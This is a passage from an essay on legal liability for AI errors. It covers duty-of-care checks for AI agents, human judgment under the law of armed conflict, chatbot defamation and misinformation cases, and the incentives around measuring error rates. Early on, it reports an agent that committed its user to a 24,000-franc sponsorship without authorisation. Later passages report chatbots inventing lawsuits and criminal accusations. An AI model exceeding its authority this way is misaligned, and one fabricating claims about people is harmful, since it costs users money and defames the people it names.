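Htin would also presume that a developer was negligent when its AI caused unexplained harm, unless the developer could prove it had followed a recognised framework such as NIST's. This part of the proposal is weaker, because a developer could rebut the presumption with complete paperwork even if nobody could effectively check its system.

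Yao's paper, from June 2026, deals with AI agents, which carry out a series of steps without a person approving each one. In one of its examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao proposes that a developer's duty of care should require a "Reasonable Agent" with four built-in checks:

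- **Constraint verification:** the agent tests each planned action against the limits of what the user authorised.
- **Epistemic transparency:** it makes clear which of its statements are uncertain or unsupported.
- **Runtime grounding:** it confirms with the user before it departs from the plan they share.
- **Forensic logging:** it keeps a record from which a court can see where things went wrong.

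A spending limit or a request for confirmation would have stopped the Davos agreement. These checks require a person's attention at the moment it matters, which people are better at giving than continuous attention. They could still fail if an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and the user learns to click "yes". A court applying Yao's standard would have to consider how many requests the agent made as well as whether it made the important one.

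The log may be the most useful of the four for injured people, who often cannot prove what happened. California's AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The log would help a court divide responsibility among these parties.

### Whether the law of armed conflict requires human judgment

Hospitals may decide whether a person should check each result, unless a regulator requires a check. Some lawyers believe the law of armed conflict gives armies no such choice, because it requires a human to judge each attack.

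In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, Jensen (2020) disagrees. He argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not specify who or what must carry it out, and he expects that machines may one day do it as well as people or better. He also points out that states have discussed autonomous weapons for years without agreeing that the law requires a person to select targets.

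The International Committee of the Red Cross takes the opposite view. In a 2019 paper that Jensen quotes, it held that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions require "context-specific judgements" by the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. On this view, an army may use AI, including decision support systems, only if the design still lets those people make these judgements.

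The wording of Article 57 gives the Red Cross some support because it addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Anna Greipl notes in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) that this is one of the few places where the law visibly assumes a human decision-maker. Jensen could answer that a commander who decides to use an autonomous system has planned the attack, even if software later picks the target. Masahiro Kurosaki, whom Jensen cites, goes further and thinks the law focuses on people because only people could make such decisions when states wrote the rules.

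Greipl's own argument is a problem for both sides. She thinks the law is based on an ideal officer who reasons without bias and stays in control of his tools, whereas real officers under pressure tend to trust the machine. Software might, for instance, wrongly flag a disabled civilian as a threat because of an unusual way of walking, and an officer who held the same assumptions that were built into the software would not notice the mistake. She doubts that giving officers more time to think would be enough, and wants armies to examine a system's built-in assumptions from the design stage onwards.

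Some evidence suggests that military training helps. Kahn (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with similar members of the public. Participants identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets trusted the algorithm more appropriately and were less prone to automation bias. But they were answering a survey in safety, so the results are a poor guide to how an officer behaves when he or she must approve hundreds of names before morning.

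On target verification, Jensen and the Red Cross differ less in practice than they seem to. Even if no rule specifically requires human judgment, using analysts is a feasible precaution if they can spot civilians whom the software has wrongly flagged and have time to look. Officers using Lavender reportedly confirmed only that a flagged person was a man. On the Red Cross's view, an officer who does only that has hardly judged whether the man is a fighter.

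The two views conflict if a machine becomes better at verification than the people who check it. Suppose software working alone wrongly selects 2 civilians in every 100 targets, but officers who review its choices attack 4 because they override correct decisions. Under Jensen's reading, the army could drop the review, and the duty to take feasible precautions might even require it to. The Red Cross would still insist on a person, even though two more civilians would be attacked. It could argue that verification is only part of the analysis. Someone must also decide how many civilian deaths a military advantage is worth, and a low error rate in verification does not qualify a machine to make that decision.

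## Whether knowing the error rate makes the deployer more blameworthy

A deployer needs error counts to judge its human checks, but those counts can also become evidence against it. A patient whose tumour the hospital group missed could argue that the group expected 50 patients to go undiagnosed and used the program anyway, and that this is worse than using it without knowing. In May 2025 a court in Georgia rejected a simple version of this argument.

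### The radio host and the invented lawsuit

On May 3, 2023, the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had brought against Washington State's attorney general. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*, ChatGPT first answered that it could not open the link. After more questions, it described a different lawsuit, in which the foundation's founder accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement, and produced the full text of a complaint. Riehl discovered within about an hour and a half that no such lawsuit existed, and he published nothing.

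Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, which required him to prove at least negligence. His lawyer argued that "a prudent man would take care not to unleash a system" that makes up false statements about people. In his *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Walters added that OpenAI plainly knew about the problem, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anybody on Earth. Walters compared the company to a neighbourhood gossip who admits that a story may be false and then tells it. He argued that this knowledge also proved "actual malice", which public figures must prove in American defamation cases and which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is.

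Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI, and Goldman quotes her reasoning at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. She found no case holding a publisher negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. Under Walters's argument, OpenAI would be liable for every error if it operated ChatGPT at all, "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of ...", which would be strict liability rather than negligence.

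The Hand formula leads to the same conclusion, because it tests a precaution the defendant did not take. Walters's precaution was to keep ChatGPT off the market, which would have deprived users of all its benefits. ChatGPT had already answered that it could not open the link, so he could have argued for a narrower precaution, such as designing it to keep declining. TLPC, a technology law clinic that filed a brief in the case, suggested that courts could require claimants to identify a reasonable alternative design, according to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*.

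Walters offered no testimony, documents or expert report to show that OpenAI was negligent, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing AI errors, and nobody contradicted him. A claimant with her own expert might get a different result.

The decision came from a single trial judge, so other courts do not have to follow it. It also concerned defamation, where American judges are careful not to restrict speech, and they have less reason for such caution when a hospital misses a tumour. Cason also rejected the claim on two other grounds, each sufficient on its own. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, and Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damages. Goldman thinks the claim was so weak that the case offers only limited guidance.

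### The passenger who believed the chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt won against the airline over wrong information from its chatbot. He had booked flights after his grandmother died. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada in fact refused applications made after travel, as a page linked in the chatbot's answer explained.

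Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded the customer, Moffatt, C$650.88 in damages.

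The tribunal did not ask how often the chatbot made mistakes or what the airline should have done to prevent this one. Air Canada provided no information about how the chatbot worked, and McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that it may not have used AI. The tribunal came close to treating one wrong answer as proof of negligence, which Cason refused to do.

The facts explain most of the difference. Moffatt reasonably believed the chatbot's answer and lost money, whereas Riehl checked ChatGPT's answer and Walters lost nothing. OpenAI also presented evidence of its precautions, which Air Canada did not. Air Canada had written the policy its chatbot got wrong, so it could have tested the chatbot on an obvious question about it within minutes. OpenAI could not have listed in advance every false statement ChatGPT might make about a stranger.

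When Moffatt complained, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so the airline could update the chatbot. If it had given another passenger the same answer six months later, Air Canada would have been much more clearly to blame, because the airline would have known about that particular mistake.

### The activist who complained first

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google ignored repeated complaints of this kind. The Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) sets out his account. In December 2023 he complained publicly that Google's chatbot Bard had falsely linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee wrote to him and tried to help, but later told him she had failed and had resigned. He complained again in February 2024, and sent letters on July 31 and August 12, 2025, which Google's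 legal department received.

The activist's lawsuit concerns 22 outputs from Google's AI tools between August 14 and October 17, 2025. They include false accusations of sexual assault, an invented criminal record, and four statements that he took part in the January 6, 2021 US Capitol riot. Google does not contend that any of the 22 are true. Its spokesman said the claims mostly concerned errors in Bard that the company had addressed in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*.

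On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case, partly because of Starbuck's complaints. She contrasted the case with *Walters*, where the claimant had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the output would probably be false. Starbuck alleges that he had told Google about the problem before any of the 22 outputs appeared.

Judge Adams had not seen Starbuck's letters and did not know whether they identified any particular false statement, so her ruling does not establish that they were specific enough. She held only that they might have been, and that they might have reached the people responsible, because a Delaware claimant only has to show at this stage that success is possible. She also relied on other allegations, including one that a chatbot had generated an admission that Google deliberately engineered it to damage people such as Starbuck. He will later have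 to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence.

If Starbuck complained in his letters only about the false riot claim, they would be strong evidence that Google knew about that claim, but weaker evidence that it knew its system would invent an assault conviction. The letters would prove more if a single remedy could have prevented both falsehoods, such as making the system decline questions about his criminal record.

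### A known rate and a known fault

The hospital group's position would change similarly if it learned about a specific fault. Suppose a software update in March makes the AI worse at reading scans from one old scanner, which produces 2,000 scans a year. The fault would cause ten extra misses a year. Radiologists could catch eight of them by rereading every scan from that machine, which would cost 40,000 and prevent harm worth 320,000.

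Once the managers know this, they know where the errors are and what to do about them. They are entitled to some time to confirm the finding. But if they read the report in March and have still done nothing by December, they are reckless, not just negligent, because they have knowingly left patients exposed to a serious risk that they could easily have removed.

In many American states, juries can award punitive damages for recklessness, to punish the defendant and deter others rather than compensate the victim. Punitive damages made up most of the Tesla verdict. English courts rarely award them for negligence. Pasquale's *Data-Informed Duties in AI Development* similarly proposes that companies that train AI on inaccurate or unsuitable data should compensate anyone they harm, and should also face punitive damages if they use faulty data repeatedly or wilfully.

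The managers also know about the 30 misses that remain after the targeted rereading, but they have a good reason for not preventing them, because rereading all the other scans would cost more than it saved. Even a breach of the Hand formula is not necessarily reckless. If rereading the old scanner's output cost 300,000 instead of 40,000, the group should still do it to prevent harm worth 320,000, but managers who decided against it might only have made a poor judgement.

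### The Pinto and the price of a life

In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. Its driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, the jury heard that Ford's own crash tests had revealed the weakness of the fuel tank, and that Ford could have made it safer at little cost. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge reduced this to $3.5 million, and a California appeal court upheld the reduced award in 1981. The case for punitive damages was strong because Ford had known about a specific fault with a cheap remedy.

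The case is better known for a calculation that Ford made about an $11 change to reduce fires:

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.00 million |
| Serious burns avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.06 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.47 million |
| Total benefit | | | $49.53 million |
| Vehicles to change | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.50 million |

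The popular account that Ford rejected an $11 alteration to each Pinto because of a cost-benefit analysis is misleading. MacCoun recalls the outrage at this news in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*. The law professor Gary Schwartz showed in 1991 that Ford had prepared the analysis for federal regulators. It concerned fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end crashes, and covered American cars and light trucks in general. The judge in *Grimshaw* did not admit it as evidence.

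The calculation also used a very low value for a life, based mostly on lost earnings. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, argues that companies should use the "value of a statistical life", which reflects what people accept for taking small risks. If workers earn an extra $910 a year for jobs that carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, then 10,000 workers together receive an extra $9.1 million for one expected death. The US Department of Transportation was using that figure when he wrote, and it equals roughly $1.7 million in early-1970s prices. In Ford's table, the $11 change becomes worthwhile if a death is valued at more than about $690,000, so a better analysis would have supported the change.

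The hospital group's average of 40,000 per miss might have the same weakness. Suppose the group measured costs in dollars and counted each death as $9.1 million. If just one missed patient in 75 died because of the miss, the average harm would pass $120,000, the point at which rereading every scan becomes worthwhile.

### How jurors treat companies that do the sums

A better analysis might not have helped Ford with a jury. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages over burns to people in a Chevrolet Malibu, partly because GM had analysed the cost of preventing such injuries. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested whether jurors punish this kind of analysis. He gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service a description of a car accident. The versions differed in whether and how the company had analysed the risk.

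Even a sound analysis did not make punitive damages less likely, and the working paper's abstract reports that analyses made them more frequent. Participants awarded more when the company had placed a higher value on life, as government agencies do. Viscusi explains that they used the company's figure as a starting point for the award.

Two later experiments in Viscusi (2002, *Punitive Damages*) also found that mock jurors punished companies for weighing risk against cost. The size of the awards depended on how lawyers presented the analysis, and the jurors failed to follow instructions designed to produce economically efficient awards.

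These experiments are limited, partly because reading a scenario differs from sitting through a trial. According to Multinational Monitor (1999), Exxon funded work by Viscusi on punitive damages in 1998, when it was fighting a $5 billion punitive award over an oil spill. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Lempert criticised related experiments by Viscusi and Reid Hastie as a failed argument for reform. MacCoun was not surprised by the main result, given the public reaction to the Pinto. Some participants may also have understood the Hand formula but rejected it on rights-based grounds.

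### How jurors treat a doctor when they know the error rate

In a 2025 experiment published in *NEJM AI*, however, learning an AI's error rate made mock jurors more lenient toward a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). When the AI had missed the bleed too, half of the jurors sided with the patient, but only a third did when the researchers also told them the AI's false omission rate. Jurors judged the radiologist more harshly if the AI had found the bleed, but learning its error rate made them more lenient in that case too.

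The false omission rate, the share of scans marked clear that show disease, can make a system look much better than its miss rate does. The hospital group's AI has a miss rate of 5 per cent, but if it has no false positives, only 50 of the 99,050 scans it marks as clear show disease, a false omission rate of about 0.05 per cent. Even a useless program that marked every scan as clear would have a false omission rate of only 1 per cent. A hospital's lawyer would naturally quote the false omission rate, so the patient's lawyer should make sure jurors also hear the miss rate.

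The results may differ because jurors take an error rate as a sign that some misses are hard to avoid, but take a company's cost analysis as a sign that it could have paid to prevent the injury and chose not to. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this. They also don't test a case like the hospital group's, in which managers both know the error rate and decide how many scans to reread.

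How a radiologist works with the AI can also matter. In a 2026 follow-up with nearly 300 mock jurors, 75 per cent faulted a radiologist who had read the scan once, and 53 per cent faulted one who had read it twice, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. AJMC (2026) cautions that the study cannot predict real verdicts, and that nobody knows whether a second reading would help the radiologist when the AI has also missed the abnormality. All these results matter less in countries where court-appointed experts, not lay jurors, determine liability. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) studied that difference in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* because most earlier evidence came from American jurors.

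### What a warning achieves

OpenAI had repeatedly warned Riehl that ChatGPT could be wrong. Cason treated the warnings as a reason Riehl would not have believed the output, and as evidence that OpenAI had not acted with actual malice. Walters argued that they proved the company knew it was spreading falsehoods. Both views have some merit, because a warning is evidence that a company knew about a problem and that it did something about it.

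AEI, a Washington think tank, published an argument that the ruling encourages companies to be open about their products' faults. But Goldman observes that there would be little point in bringing such cases if a general disclaimer were always enough. A company could then add a sentence to its website and avoid liability for a fault it could easily have fixed.

A warning prevents harm only if it changes what somebody does. A doctor who reads that a chatbot makes mistakes may look up a drug dose, but she still won't know which answers are wrong. If she sees the warning every day, she may stop noticing it. A warning that a program performs badly on scans from one old scanner is much more useful, because the hospital can reread those scans or send them to someone else.

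A warning protects the person a false statement is about only if the user acts on it. Walters never saw OpenAI's warnings, but they helped to protect him because Riehl checked. Warnings work less well when the audience is large. If a million people read a false accusation and warnings lead 95 per cent of them to disbelieve it, 50,000 people still believe it. Starbuck alleges that false statements about him reached more than 2.8 million users, though that figure came from the chatbot. Judge Adams put off considering Google's disclaimers until later in the case because she had no evidence of what those users had seen.

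According to an article on Inforrm, a media law blog, a claimant bringing a case like *Walters* in an English court would have to show serious harm to his reputation, which is difficult if the only reader did not believe the accusation. The article adds that disclaimers may carry less weight as people come to trust AI more.

Warnings protect strangers from physical injury even less reliably. A pedestrian cannot read the notice on a car's screen, and a patient never sees the manual for the program that reads her scan. A supplier that tells the hospital group about the faulty scanner has a better defence, but the group can no longer claim ignorance. English law prevents a business from using a notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. In American product liability, a warning is generally no substitute for a reasonably safe design. A warning therefore helps a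 defendant most when the user can act on it and the defendant could not have removed the danger cheaply.

### The reward for not measuring

If knowing about a risk can lead to punitive damages, companies may prefer not to know. Ramakrishnan thinks liability could discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks. This worries him because the public relies heavily on developers to discover what their models might do. He calls liability on its own "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse".

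Negligence law's objective test reduces but does not remove a deployer's incentive to avoid measuring its system's error rate. Punitive damages usually require proof that the defendant was actually aware of the risk, although courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Patients also find it harder to prove ordinary negligence if nobody has counted the errors.

Suppose the hospital group is considering an audit that costs 30,000 and has a one-in-five chance of revealing a fault like the one with the old scanner. If there is a fault, fixing it costs 40,000 and prevents harm worth 320,000.

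| | No audit | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of the audit and any fix | 0 | 38,000 |
| Expected harm that a fix would prevent | 64,000 | 0 |
| Group's expected cost if one injured patient in ten can prove her claim | 6,400 | 38,000 |
| Group's expected cost if every injured patient can prove her claim | 64,000 | 38,000 |

The audit's benefit to society exceeds its cost, but if only one patient in ten can prove her claim, the group saves 31,600 by skipping it. The group has a financial reason to do the audit only if at least about six in ten can. These figures leave out punitive damages, which add a further risk if the group finds a fault and decides that fixing it would cost too much.

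Viscusi believes fear of juries has already had this effect on carmakers. In 2014 GM recalled cars with a faulty ignition switch that had caused at least 13 deaths. A 315-page report that GM commissioned mentioned no safety studies of the switch. GM had told staff to avoid the word "defect", and employees described a "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to act but nobody intended to. Viscusi traces this culture to earlier cases in which juries punished carmakers for analysing risks.

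His explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial, since companies can have other reasons for discouraging bad news. Ignorance also did not protect GM for long. The regulator fined GM only $35 million, or $2.7 million for each of the 13 deaths, but in 2015 the company agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal case.

The most direct reply is to require testing. Pasquale would have regulators set standards for how companies collect, analyse and use data, which courts would use to decide what reasonable care requires. One of his examples is software that detects skin cancer. Doctors and computer scientists have warned that it may work less well on darker skin, so a developer that never tested it on people with darker skin could not use a lack of evidence of a problem as an excuse.

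If the law required the hospital group to test each scanner, patients could prove a breach by showing that a test was missing, but they would still have to show that the test would have revealed the fault. A general requirement would also mean that every hospital had error figures, so no hospital would look worse in court simply for having collected them. A regulator could begin by requiring tests for the conditions that researchers have identified and those that users report, though it could not list every condition worth testing.

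Test results are of little use if the company that receives them has no reason to act on them. Pasquale cites research on electronic health record contracts, some of which protect software suppliers from liability for faults that hospitals have repeatedly reported to them. Lawmakers could make such clauses unenforceable once a supplier knows about a dangerous fault.

Even with a duty to test, honest companies would fear how a jury might react to their calculations. Viscusi would give risk analyses legal protection, but would expect companies to value lives much more highly than Ford did. If that protection kept the analyses out of court, patients would lose some of their best evidence. A narrower rule would let jurors see an analysis when deciding whether the hospital was negligent, but not award punitive damages just because the hospital had made one. They could still award punitive damages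 if the hospital had deliberately undervalued its patients' lives, or had done nothing when its own figures showed that a precaution was clearly worth taking.
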